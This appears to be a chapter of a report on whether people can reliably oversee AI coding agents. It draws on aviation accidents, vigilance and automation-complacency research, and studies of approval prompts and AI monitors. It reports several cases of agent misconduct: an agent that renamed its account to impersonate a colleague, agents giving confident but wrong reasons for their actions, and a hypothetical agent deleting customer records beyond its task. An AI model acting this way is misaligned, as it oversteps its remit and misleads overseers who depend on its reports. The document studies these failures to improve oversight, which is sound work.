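On 29 October 2018, one sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the other. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew corrected it, and about five seconds later MCAS did it again. The crew extended the flaps for almost two minutes and then retracted them. Over the next six minutes MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The crew countered each movement, but the last few only partly. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

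Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. Its sensor readings differed by 59 degrees. The captain began to correct MCAS's first nose-down movement about three seconds after it ended. After the second, the crew discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data suggest they used them. But the stabiliser was still holding the nose down, so they had to keep pulling on the controls. The data suggest the electric motor was on again about 32 seconds before the crash. The pilots made two brief corrections, and five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again.

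The Ethiopian captain reached for the correct switches within seconds, much as Boeing had assumed. But recognising the problem and choosing the right procedure took longer, while several alarms competed for the crew's attention. Knowing how quickly someone can press a switch therefore does little to predict how long they will take to understand why they should.

On the flight before the Lion Air crash, a different crew faced the same fault in the same aircraft. After several nose-down movements, the captain turned the motor off with the cutout switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return and turned it off again. The crew completed the flight, so a designer who had seen only that flight might have concluded that pilots could cope. The NTSB found that the three crews had each responded differently and that none had responded as Boeing assumed.

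The board relied on preliminary accident reports and acknowledged that design, training and experience also affect how pilots respond. It concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. It recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to take all such alerts into account and develop better methods for testing assumptions about pilots.

A company would make the same mistake if it timed its engineer with one agent and one suspicious command on a quiet morning. In practice, a bad deletion might happen during an outage, while customers are complaining and the other three agents are asking for approval. The company should time the engineer under conditions like those.

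### Checking a sample, or only the results

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) treats overseeing agents as a problem of allocating attention. An obvious way to save attention is to check fewer actions. Factories inspect a sample of what they make, and good managers judge people by their results without watching everything they do.

Checking a small sample of an agent's actions works well for finding common faults, but it lets most rare, dangerous actions through. If an agent mishandles one action in 20, an engineer who checks 20 actions in an hour has a 64 percent chance of seeing at least one mistake, and can then correct the agent's instructions. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the engineer has a 2 percent chance of seeing one in an hour and an 11 percent chance over a six-hour day.

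*Cadence* (2026) tested less frequent checking with an AI monitor that inspected a coding agent's work every 3, 5, 9 or 15 steps and offered guidance. When the agent was doing well, it solved at least 88 percent of its tasks, and the interval hardly mattered. When the agent was in trouble, the share it solved fell from 24 percent with checks every 3 steps to 14 percent with checks every 15. A human overseer might do better or worse than the monitor, but would also not know in advance which runs need closer attention.

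Reviewing only the results works when the agent's actions are reversible and its faults are visible, such as when a repository change makes a test fail. An email that gives every customer the wrong price is an obvious mistake, but nobody can unsend it. A wrong rounding rule is hard to spot, even though it is easy to correct. Deleting inactive customers is both irreversible and hard to spot, because the page becomes faster, as the engineer asked, and doesn't show the missing invoices.

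*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for a reply. A person reviewing the result would have seen that the agent had not fetched the code, but could easily have missed the renamed account, which the agent never changed back.

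The same study used an AI model to trace the errors in 95 failed runs. The typical error entered about a fifth of the way through and became visible much later. Returning the agent to its state before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs. In most of the others, the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. A reviewer who finds a bad result may therefore have a lot of work to undo, although the study looked only at failures and so cannot show how often reviewing results is good enough.

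The renamed account also suggests a better way to save attention. The agent took 98 actions, but only two changed anything outside the agent. If 15 of the 120 actions the engineer oversees each hour were irreversible, checking just those would take a little over 11 of the 15 minutes available. The engineer could then check a sample of the rest or look at their results. But something has to identify those 15 correctly before they run. If it puts the customer deletion among the other 105, the engineer probably won't see the command until the invoices have gone.

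## Checking whether attention lasts when faults are rare

An engineer with plenty of time for every command can still approve a dangerous one without taking it in. Psychologists have found at least three separate causes. Attention fades during a long watch, people overlook things that rarely appear, and they stop checking a machine whose performance never seems to change. Rest helps mainly with the first, so the term "approval fatigue", which people who write about AI agents often use, describes only part of the problem.

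### Attention fades during a long watch

During the Second World War, British airmen on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips that marked German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked for research into the problem, and in 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published the classic experiment on it.

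Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in single steps and report its occasional double steps. Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent after half an hour of a two-hour session and then declined more slowly, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter about military crews. Later studies with other tasks found that accuracy usually stopped declining within 20 to 35 minutes.

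*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reports that a telephone call or a half-hour break reduced or removed the decline, as did telling people how well they were doing. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect, so a company should not expect much from a memo asking engineers to read prompts carefully.

Mackworth's test is closest to the job of an overseer who watches agents run and has to interrupt them. It is less like approving prompts, because a prompt waits for an answer and a double step was gone in a moment. The research is less clear about people who watch several things at once. In one experiment with three displays, performance declined from the first signal. In others with 6 to 36 sources, it hardly declined over several hours, though people missed signals throughout. We therefore can't predict from Mackworth's results how long an engineer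 watching four agents will stay alert.

### People miss what they rarely see

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed that people searching pictures for a target miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This happens even when people can look at the picture for as long as they like, so the misses are not just a result of looking away at the wrong moment. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) report in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that making targets rarer has raised the share missed from 10 percent to 30 or 40 percent in such experiments.

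Experts at work show the same effect. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service. They spread the cases over nine months, so that only about 1 percent of the mammograms the radiologists read showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a single session, knowing it was a study, and missed 12 percent. The setting changed as well as the rarity, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rarity. But Evans and colleagues point out that radiologists would be expected to try harder for patients they believed were real.

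Psychologists distinguish between a person's sensitivity, or how well they can tell a target from a harmless item, and their criterion, or how much evidence they need before reporting a target. Caruso and colleagues note that earlier research consistently attributes the effect mainly to the criterion. People who expect to find nothing need more evidence, which is sensible in most of life. As a result, they miss more targets but usually raise fewer false alarms.

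Feedback seems to strengthen the habit. In several studies that Caruso and colleagues review, people became more reluctant to report rare targets only when they were told after each answer whether they were right, because they were mostly told that nothing had been there. An engineer gets similar feedback all day, since approvals almost never lead to visible problems. Even approving the deletion that removes the invoices would probably look harmless for months.

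In one set of laboratory searches, people missed targets they had noticed because they answered too fast, and they corrected themselves when they had the chance. Giving the engineer a few seconds to take back an approval might therefore prevent some mistakes, though it will not help an engineer who never noticed the danger.

The engineer's dangerous commands, at one in 1,000, are rarer than the cancers. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, analysed millions of searches for targets whose rarity varied widely. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players of a game searched for 78 illegal items and found 92 percent of those that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

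Suppose the engineer did as well as the players. If one command in 100 were dangerous, the engineer would receive 7.2 dangerous commands a day and miss 8 percent of them, or 0.58. At one in 1,000, the engineer would receive 0.72 and miss 73 percent, or 0.53. The agents would be ten times safer, but almost as many dangerous commands would get through. Judging a command is different from spotting an object in a picture, so these numbers shouldn't be used for planning, but they show how missing a larger share of rare faults can cancel much of the benefit of a safer agent.

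### People stop checking a steady machine

The third effect concerns people who supervise automation while busy with something else. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments that tested 40 people on a simple flight simulation. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report from the same research group, describes the first experiment, with 24 people, in more detail.

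The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored four gauges and corrected the faults it detected. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. The software missed either two or seven of them, and the participant had ten seconds to notice each missed fault. For half the participants, the software's reliability stayed the same until the software shut down near the end. For the others, it switched between the two levels every ten minutes.

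People whose software kept changing were soon catching more than 80 percent of the faults it missed, while people with steady software caught far fewer. Whether the steady software missed two faults or seven made no significant difference, so its consistency seems to have mattered more than its accuracy. When watching the gauges was the only task, people caught missed faults very efficiently with either kind of software.

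The researchers called this complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a later review, found it in experts as well as beginners and reported that simple practice did not cure it. The software in the experiment was much less reliable than a coding agent that makes one dangerous mistake in 1,000 actions. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that software with 99 or 100 percent reliability could also leave people unprepared when it failed completely, but they did not test this.

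### What each effect predicts for approval prompts

All three effects lead to the same click, but they respond to different changes in the job.

| Effect | What makes it worse | What to expect from the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Decline of vigilance | a long watch without a break | more misses late in a session, fewer after a rest |
| Rare-target effect | very few dangerous commands | many misses even when fresh, and more as the agents improve |
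| Complacency | steady automation and other work to do | misses while coding between prompts, fewer when checking is the only job |

Adding harmless prompts lengthens the time an engineer must stay alert, makes each dangerous prompt a smaller share of the total, and leaves less time for the engineer's other work. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) therefore argues that asking for approval more often can make an agent less safe. Its example compares a reviewer who gets five requests and reads them all with one who approves the three-hundredth out of habit.

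### One dangerous command in each session

In August 2026 Anthropic published a large direct test. It recruited 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but weren't told which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester allowed it, though the command never ran.

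Only 143 of the 1,053 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the dangerous command. Claude Code's automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent, and the testers refused only six that it would have allowed. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but about 5 percent of those after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check did equally well throughout.

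Fatigue probably explains some of the decline, but testers who see 50 harmless prompts also learn to expect harmless prompts, which is how the rare-target effect works. The testers who saw 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. About 83 percent of testers approved the dangerous command early on, when they had little reason to be tired, so rest could at best bring the approval rate back to that level.

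People can do much better when faults are common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 34 people outside the software industry to approve or refuse each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant. Seven actions went beyond the task, and participants blocked these 59.6 percent of the time. They also had plain descriptions of each action and far fewer prompts, so rarity explains at most part of the difference from Anthropic's result. Some approvals also look deliberate. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do, but only seven let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

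### How far Anthropic's result carries over

With 1,053 testers, chance would move the 13.6 percent figure by only about two points either way. The larger uncertainty is whether engineers behave like the testers. An engineer protecting their own project might read more carefully than the testers, who worked in an environment built for the study, where deleting a database did no real harm. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the commands they saw were clearly dangerous. An engineer could easily do worse on the command that would delete inactive customers along with their invoices, because it looks like routine maintenance.

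Anthropic was also changing its product's default when it published the study, and it promotes the new default partly because customers who use it produce more. The result is too large to dismiss for that reason, but an independent repeat would be valuable. The programmer Simon Willison found it easy to believe that people approve prompts out of habit, but pointed out that the automated check would still have let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands.

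The check does somewhat worse on real mistakes. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which Anthropic published earlier in the year, reports that the check missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. The August study doesn't contradict Anthropic's advice that people should review high-stakes changes themselves, because few of the study's testers seem to have reviewed carefully.

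Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. An AI model graded how much harm each session did and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that nobody had explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. But Anthropic included only sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. If those systems flag more harmless sessions under the automated check, the percentage for that check will be lower even if it prevents no harm. Users also chose between manual approval and the automated check themselves, and may choose differently for risky work. The comparison is therefore much weaker evidence than the experiment.

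### Why users approve 97 percent of prompts

Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of its permission prompts. Anthropic takes this high rate as a sign that many of them click by reflex, and points out that the same users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude proposes, so they are willing to say no. Users also try to avoid prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and about half of the active users of the command-line version have written a rule that allows certain commands in advance.

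Alternatively, users may approve nearly everything because nearly everything is safe. When they reject a plan, it is often because they prefer a different approach, not because the plan is dangerous. A plan also gives the user much more information than a typical approval prompt. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, the least informative format in use. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found 31 in which the prompt did not give the user enough information to decide. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains, so even a user who reads every word of the prompt may approve it.

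It can even make sense for the engineer to skip the check. Checking 1,000 commands at 45 seconds each takes twelve and a half hours and finds at most one dangerous command. Skipping the checks is reasonable if the damage would take an hour to repair, but not if the command would destroy tax records. The approval log looks the same in both cases.

We cannot tell from the approval rate which reading is right, as the earlier comparison of a careful and a careless engineer showed. If each engineer refuses 30 prompts in 1,000, both approve 97 percent, even if only one refused the dangerous command.

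People give mixed accounts of how carefully they check agents' requests. In *Let the Agent Do It*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Of these, 47.7 percent said they read the requests carefully, 20.6 percent said they approve by default, and 33.6 percent said they had become less careful over time. About three-quarters said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. That would be a sensible way to save attention if they recognise the risky requests.

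The swapped command measures how often people refuse when they should, because the experimenter knows the right answer. A count of ordinary approvals can't show this. The testers refused dangerous commands about four and a half times as often as Claude Code's users refuse prompts in general. The two groups are different, so the ratio is rough, but it suggests that the testers were not clicking entirely at random, even though they let more than six in seven dangerous commands through.

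The design does not show why a particular tester approved. Some may not have looked, some may have misunderstood the command, and some may have decided that a test environment was not worth protecting. Anthropic's account also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. That figure would help to show whether they had trouble telling harmful commands from harmless ones (poor sensitivity) or were reluctant to refuse any command (a high criterion). A company that plants harmless faults in its own prompts can record how often reviewers refuse the prompts with faults and how often they refuse the ones without.

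### What gets past the engineer

The engineer's four agents submit 720 actions a day, of which 0.72 are dangerous on average. If the engineer refuses 13.6 percent of the dangerous actions, about 0.62 a day get through, or 3.1 of the 3.6 in a working week. More may get through if the engineer catches fewer after the fiftieth prompt, which comes after 25 minutes at 120 prompts an hour. If they catch 17 percent of dangerous actions before that point and 5 percent for the rest of the day, they catch slightly under 6 percent overall, and 3.4 a week get through.

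Breaks would improve this only a little. If a rest every hour fully restored the engineer's attention, the share of dangerous commands they caught would rise to 10 percent, which is about one more every seven weeks. The engineer should have the breaks anyway, but the company can't count them as a safeguard.

In the interdependence table, the engineer had a yellow rating for noticing that the deletion needs scrutiny. Anthropic's figures would justify lowering it to orange, which means the engineer needs help. But those figures come from other people in another setting, so the company should mark the rating as provisional until it has tested its own engineer with planted faults, both early and late in the session, with the usual coding work between prompts.

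## Checking whether the overseer understands the situation

An engineer can stop and read every word of the command that deletes inactive customers without learning that the database would delete their invoices too, because the screen doesn't show this. Having enough time and being well rested would help the engineer look for that fact, but only if something gave them a reason to look.

### Three levels of awareness

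In 1988 Mica Endsley divided situation awareness into three levels, perception, comprehension and projection, and the National Academies use the same definition for people who work with AI. For a driver, seeing brake lights is perception, realising that the traffic has stopped is comprehension, and foreseeing that the car will reach the queue in four seconds is projection.

For the engineer and the deletion command, the levels might look like this:

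| Level | What the engineer has to know | A question that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | the command acts on the live database | Which database will this command change? |
| Comprehension | deleting an account also deletes its invoices | What else will disappear with the accounts? |
| Projection | the company will be unable to show those invoices to the tax authorities | What will go wrong later if you approve this? |

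An approval prompt mostly supports perception. Here, the engineer would have to supply the other two levels from memory or go and find out.

The engineer also has to keep track of the agents. Endsley, in *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, distinguishes awareness of the task from awareness of the AI agent and of its teamwork with the human. An engineer could know the database thoroughly and still not realise that an agent has failed to speed up the page by rewriting a query and has started deleting data instead.

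Endsley's best-known way of measuring awareness came from flight simulators. The experimenter freezes the simulation without warning, blanks the displays and asks questions whose answers the experimenter already knows. A company could similarly pause the agents without warning, hide the screen and ask the engineer the questions in the table. The questions should be about what is happening now, to avoid the objection that Wickens and colleagues made to the measure used on the nuclear crews.

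Asking the engineer how well they understand what the agents are doing would be quicker but unreliable. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, reports an analysis of 37 studies in which people's ratings of their own awareness correlated very poorly with objective measures of it. She also cites a study of Tesla drivers in which 46 percent believed that Autopilot had improved their awareness and 45 percent reported becoming more complacent. Both could be true, because a driver who no longer has to steer can look around more but may also stop looking. Endsley's explanation is that awareness becomes more variable.

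People who know they have lost track of the situation usually act cautiously and look for more information, but an engineer who doesn't realize it has no reason to do either.

### When a machine makes the decision

Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how automation affects awareness in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). People made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, software that applies rules taken from specialists. The researchers varied how much of the decision the person controlled, and then the system failed.

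People who had relied on the system were slower to decide without it, and slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness. The loss was mainly in comprehension. People still perceived the basic information but understood less well what it meant for the decision. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a change from active to passive processing. Someone choosing a route has to work out how each fact affects the choice, while someone given a recommendation can take in the same facts without connecting them. Leaving people more control over the decision reduced the loss.

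The engineer who approves a finished command is in the passive position, because nothing about clicking yes requires them to compare the possible repairs.

Later evidence is mixed. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber gave 30 people a different control task. When the computer selected the option, people had higher awareness and a lower workload. They recovered less well from a failure when they had played no part in carrying out the task. The meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues also found mixed effects on awareness. A company therefore cannot assume that its engineer has lost track just because the agents make the decisions, but it has good reason to ask the questions.

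### How long drivers take to catch up

Research on automated cars gives some idea of how long people take to get back into a task. In a 2017 study, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people in a simulated car going 70 miles per hour to take over from the automation when there was no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and at that speed a car travels half a mile in 25.7 seconds. Drivers who had been busy with another task were slower, and their times varied more.

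A driver who takes over from automation may not be fully in control at first. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers' steering took about 35 to 40 seconds to settle after the automation switched off.

Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter measured understanding more directly in 2017. They showed 34 people animated clips of traffic lasting 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to place the other cars on a plan of the road and indicate how fast each was moving. Their accuracy in placing the cars stopped improving once the clips lasted 7 to 12 seconds, but their speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds. A driver needs the speeds to predict where the cars will be, so projection took longer than perception.

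These people were looking at a road, which most adults have years of practice reading. An engineer who comes back from a meeting to four agents has to work out from text what each has changed in the past hour, and will probably need minutes. A quick click to approve is no better evidence that the engineer understands the situation than a quick hand on the wheel is for a driver. If the agents carry on without approval, the company should add the time the engineer needs to catch up to the time-window test, and measure it after a real absence.

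### Where 71 silent defects went

The silent-defect study introduced earlier, *Looks Fine to Me*, shows in detail where understanding fails. Each of the 36 participants completed six short Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained a silent defect, which broke one of the task's requirements but passed the automated test that participants had to run. In the remaining two, the problem was visible because the code failed the test and a comment pointed to the problem.

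The researchers told participants that the test covered only basic functions and that passing it did not guarantee the code met every requirement. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and question the agent. They moved on once the test had passed and they were satisfied.

In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund revealed the error, because the balance should have been zero. Rerunning the supplied example and testing a cancelled charge had not revealed it.

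The 36 participants produced 71 usable results for silent defects. In 65 of these tasks, the participant did some checking beyond the required test. In 40, the checking addressed a risk relevant to the task, and in 35 it produced evidence that could reveal the defect. Participants recognised the defect in 30 tasks and fixed it in 26 of them. They fixed two more defects by another route, in at least one case just by reading the code, for a total of 28.

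Participants missed or failed to fix the remaining 43 defects. The table matches these defects to the capacities in the engineer's interdependence table. This matching is an interpretation and not part of the study.

| What happened | Capacity that failed | Defects |
|---|---|---|
| relied on the required test alone | noticing that the code needed scrutiny | 6 |
| checked only in a general way, such as by rerunning the supplied example | obtaining evidence that would expose the fault | 23 |
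| tested for a plausible but different fault | obtaining evidence that would expose the fault | 5 |
| produced revealing evidence but misread it | judging what the code does | 5 |
| recognised the defect but did not fix it | repairing the damage | 4 |

In nearly two-thirds of the failures, the participant tried to check but checked the wrong thing, and would have looked diligent to a manager. Telling participants to be more careful might have helped the six who relied on the required test, but the others needed to know what could go wrong. Similarly, the engineer could test the faster page repeatedly without finding out about the invoices.

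The second half of the experiment supports this reading. After participants saw the results of their first three tasks, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 percent. They did extra checking in roughly 92 percent of tasks in the first round and 91 percent in the second. But in the second round their checks were more often relevant, and they recognised more of what they found. They may also have become suspicious. One participant said that failing a task they had thought was fine suggested there "might be a trap".

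### What predicted success

Participants' confidence was almost useless for telling good work from bad. They gave a confidence rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 silent defects that got through (79 percent). Seeing their first-round results did not make their confidence significantly more accurate.

Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a little more informative. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the task where they succeeded. The ratings helped only when compared with the same person's other ratings, since some people call everything they do thorough. A company could ask an engineer which of the day's approvals they checked least thoroughly, but it should not compare one engineer's answers with another's.

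The time participants spent was a better sign. They averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on those where they didn't. Part of the difference must be the time the fix itself took, so the figures don't show that five more minutes would have been enough to fix the remaining defects. The agents submit 120 actions an hour, and the engineer's 15 minutes of checking in that hour would cover only one 10.8-minute task.

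The researchers also recorded gaze, heart rate, typing and cursor movements. Neither gaze nor heart rate reliably distinguished success from failure. People who fixed the defect spent more of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Software that measures an overseer's engagement by counting keystrokes could therefore easily score them lower than people who failed to fix it.

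Participants with more programming skill fixed more of their silent defects. Self-described beginners fixed 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent, and advanced programmers 57 percent, so even the advanced group left more than two in five unfixed. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the trend is in the expected direction. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. A company choosing an overseer should therefore prefer someone who knows the code to someone who knows the tool, and must also consider whether that knowledge will last.

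Participants seemed to check more carefully after a visible failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. However, the second group had only six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty. Overall, participants did about equally well on silent defects before a visible failure (39 percent) and after one (40 percent). The researchers call the short-lived effect suggestive, and a company should not build a safeguard on it. If it is real, the engineer will be most careful just after an agent makes an obvious mistake, and back to normal after the next success.

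The tasks were short and artificial, and success ranged from 8 percent on the hardest to 75 percent on the billing task, so the overall figure of 28 in 71 is not an estimate of how often an engineer would catch a silent defect. Some participants also put in less effort because nothing was at stake. On the other hand, two-thirds of the tasks contained some kind of defect, compared with the engineer's one in 1,000, and rare faults are harder to find.

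### The shortcuts developers use

Experienced developers have more at stake than people in an experiment, and they cope by taking shortcuts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Most of the 17 used agents daily. They put much of their effort into writing instructions, agreeing on a plan with the agent and breaking the work into small pieces at the start of a task, and into reviewing the results at the end. They rarely watched the agent while it worked.

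Reviewing was the hard part. One developer described their understanding of code they had not written as "very surface level". Another said they had to review everything again each time the agent fixed something, because it might also have changed something else.

Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts that the developers used in these reviews. The right-hand column applies each one to the engineer's deletion command.

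| Shortcut | What has to be true for it to work | What would happen with the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do | the agent follows the plan, and the plan covers everything that matters | the agent follows the plan exactly, and the plan does not mention invoices |
| Treat passing tests as proof that the code is right | somebody has checked that the tests cover the real requirements | the tests pass because the page is faster |
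| Skim the output, summaries and reasons for anything odd | faults look odd | the command looks like an ordinary clean-up |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | the agent knows what the person doesn't | neither of them knows about the invoices |

Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is the most troubling of these, because people then check its work least on the subjects they know least about. One developer shipped a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the lines "looked legit". Another gave the same request to two agents and felt safer when the answers matched. That is sensible if the agents tend to make different mistakes, but two agents with the same incomplete information about the database could easily both choose to delete the same accounts.

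One developer, however, read and approved every line, because colleagues would rely on the developer's exact knowledge of the code when making decisions. Several developers were much stricter with established products than with prototypes, where a mistake would do little harm.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to having more work than anyone could review in full. That seems fair, and an engineer with 7.5 seconds for each action will have to use some of them. The danger is that nobody writes down what each shortcut relies on. One developer had thought this through, and would be willing to treat the code as a black box if people took full responsibility for the tests. The company would then know that it depends on the quality of the tests, and could check it.

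### Knowing only what the agent reports

These shortcuts share the weakness that the engineer judges the agent's work by the agent's own account of it. The agent provides the plan, the summary, the stated reasons and often the tests. The engineer also uses this account to decide which actions to examine more closely, so anything the agent leaves out affects both where they look and what they conclude.

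One of the developers estimated that agents were wrong about the reasons for their actions 10 percent of the time, but still sounded confident. Asking the agent to check again may not help either. In *Looks Fine to Me*, some participants asked the agent to handle unusual cases or to write tests, which they then ran. If the agent has misunderstood a requirement, its tests may well contain the same misunderstanding.

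Besides getting a count of affected records from the database, the engineer can independently check the repository to see exactly which lines changed. A colleague who knows the requirements can also write a test before the agent starts. For each capacity in the interdependence table that depends on information, the designer can ask where the engineer gets that information and whether the engineer would still find out if the agent were mistaken.

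The agent's account may also become less useful over time. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models before their release, discusses this problem in terms of "monitorability". Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines this as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than the Institute had expected.

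That research is mainly about using AI systems to monitor agents. As UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains, such a monitor typically reviews an agent's actions and the reasoning text the agent writes while planning them. But an engineer relies on much the same material and has less time to read it. A company that has found its current agent's reports reliable should check again when it changes models.

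It should sometimes check even when there is no new model. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent which keeps a memory between sessions is no longer quite the system that anyone tested, even though nobody has announced a change. An engineer who learned in March which mistakes the agent tends to make may be watching for the wrong ones in June.

### Whether explanations and summaries help

Some experiments support the obvious remedy, which is to have the agent explain itself better. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite work in which people made better decisions when the AI explained what would have changed its answer, and other work in which people were less likely to rely on AI uncritically when it expressed uncertainty. They also cite a warning that people can misinterpret explanations because of biases and superficial features.

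A 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, is more discouraging. People solved problems in three sets of tasks with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their results, but adding explanations didn't improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. A plausible reason, given by Endsley, is that people start from the AI's recommendation and then look for information that bears on it, so they tend to find what confirms it.

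Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people relied less on an AI's wrong advice when its explanations made checking the advice easy compared with doing the task themselves. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) reports five experiments with 731 people, who worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. A highlighted path through a large maze, for example, is quick to check because people can see whether it hits a wall. The researchers argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it.

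Unlike a highlighted path, most of what a coding agent writes about its work doesn't help the engineer check it. For example, "I removed inactive accounts to reduce the size of the table" is clear, true and easy to follow, but it gives the engineer nothing to check the command against. It may even do harm, because a good reason for the deletion makes the command look more carefully considered than it was. Dhanorkar and colleagues recommend showing the agent's intent, reasoning and proposed tests beside the changed code. The proposed tests are the most promising part, as long as someone other than the agent decides whether they cover the right risks.

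Endsley argues that situation awareness depends mostly on displays that show what is happening now and what is about to happen. Explanations mostly cover why the AI took past actions. They help people build a general understanding of how it works, which is useful over the following weeks but may come too late to help them judge the command on the screen.

Summaries are still useful, because an engineer with 720 actions a day cannot read everything, and a good summary can show which agent is working on what. But for a deletion that cannot be undone, the prompt should also show the database's count of the records it would delete. *Looks Fine to Me* suggests that tools could also point out requirements that no test has covered, though the researchers did not try this.

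The company can test whether such a display works by pausing the engineer at several deletions, some with the count and some without, and asking what else will disappear with the accounts. If the engineer can answer only when the count is shown, the company should rate the engineer in the table as green for judging deletions with the display and orange without it.

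## Checking whether skill will last

An engineer who can explain in January how a deletion would affect the company's invoices may no longer be able to by December. The prompts, the agents and the engineer's job title can all stay the same, so a company that checks skill only when it approves the role will miss the loss.

Skill can be missing for three reasons. Experts lose it when they stop using it. Novices never acquire it if an agent does the work they would have learned from. A company may also stop hiring novices, so that eventually nobody is left who could become an overseer. A refresher course would help only with the first problem, because it restores skill that people once had.

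### Experts who stop practising

Airline pilots have supervised automation for decades. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. They averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours. All had learned to fly by hand on basic instruments, but only two said they ever practised with the autopilot and its related aids turned off. They still flew well by hand, leaving the assigned course only once in 48 opportunities during the arrival.

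The pilots did much worse at the thinking that flying requires. The researchers had them navigate without the flight computer, which normally tracks the aircraft's position and starts each new leg of the route. None of them practised this, and only one finished without a significant error. Seven misjudged where they had to give up the landing and climb away, and six failed to fly the published heading afterwards.

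The researchers also planted instrument faults and disabled the warnings for them. When the altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots said that something was wrong, but 12 still strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. Those 12 included all five pilots who never checked the other altimeters, which were working. Pilots who said they sometimes practised such failures did no better, possibly because airlines rehearse only a few familiar ones. An engineer may likewise sense that a command is odd but be unable to work out why.

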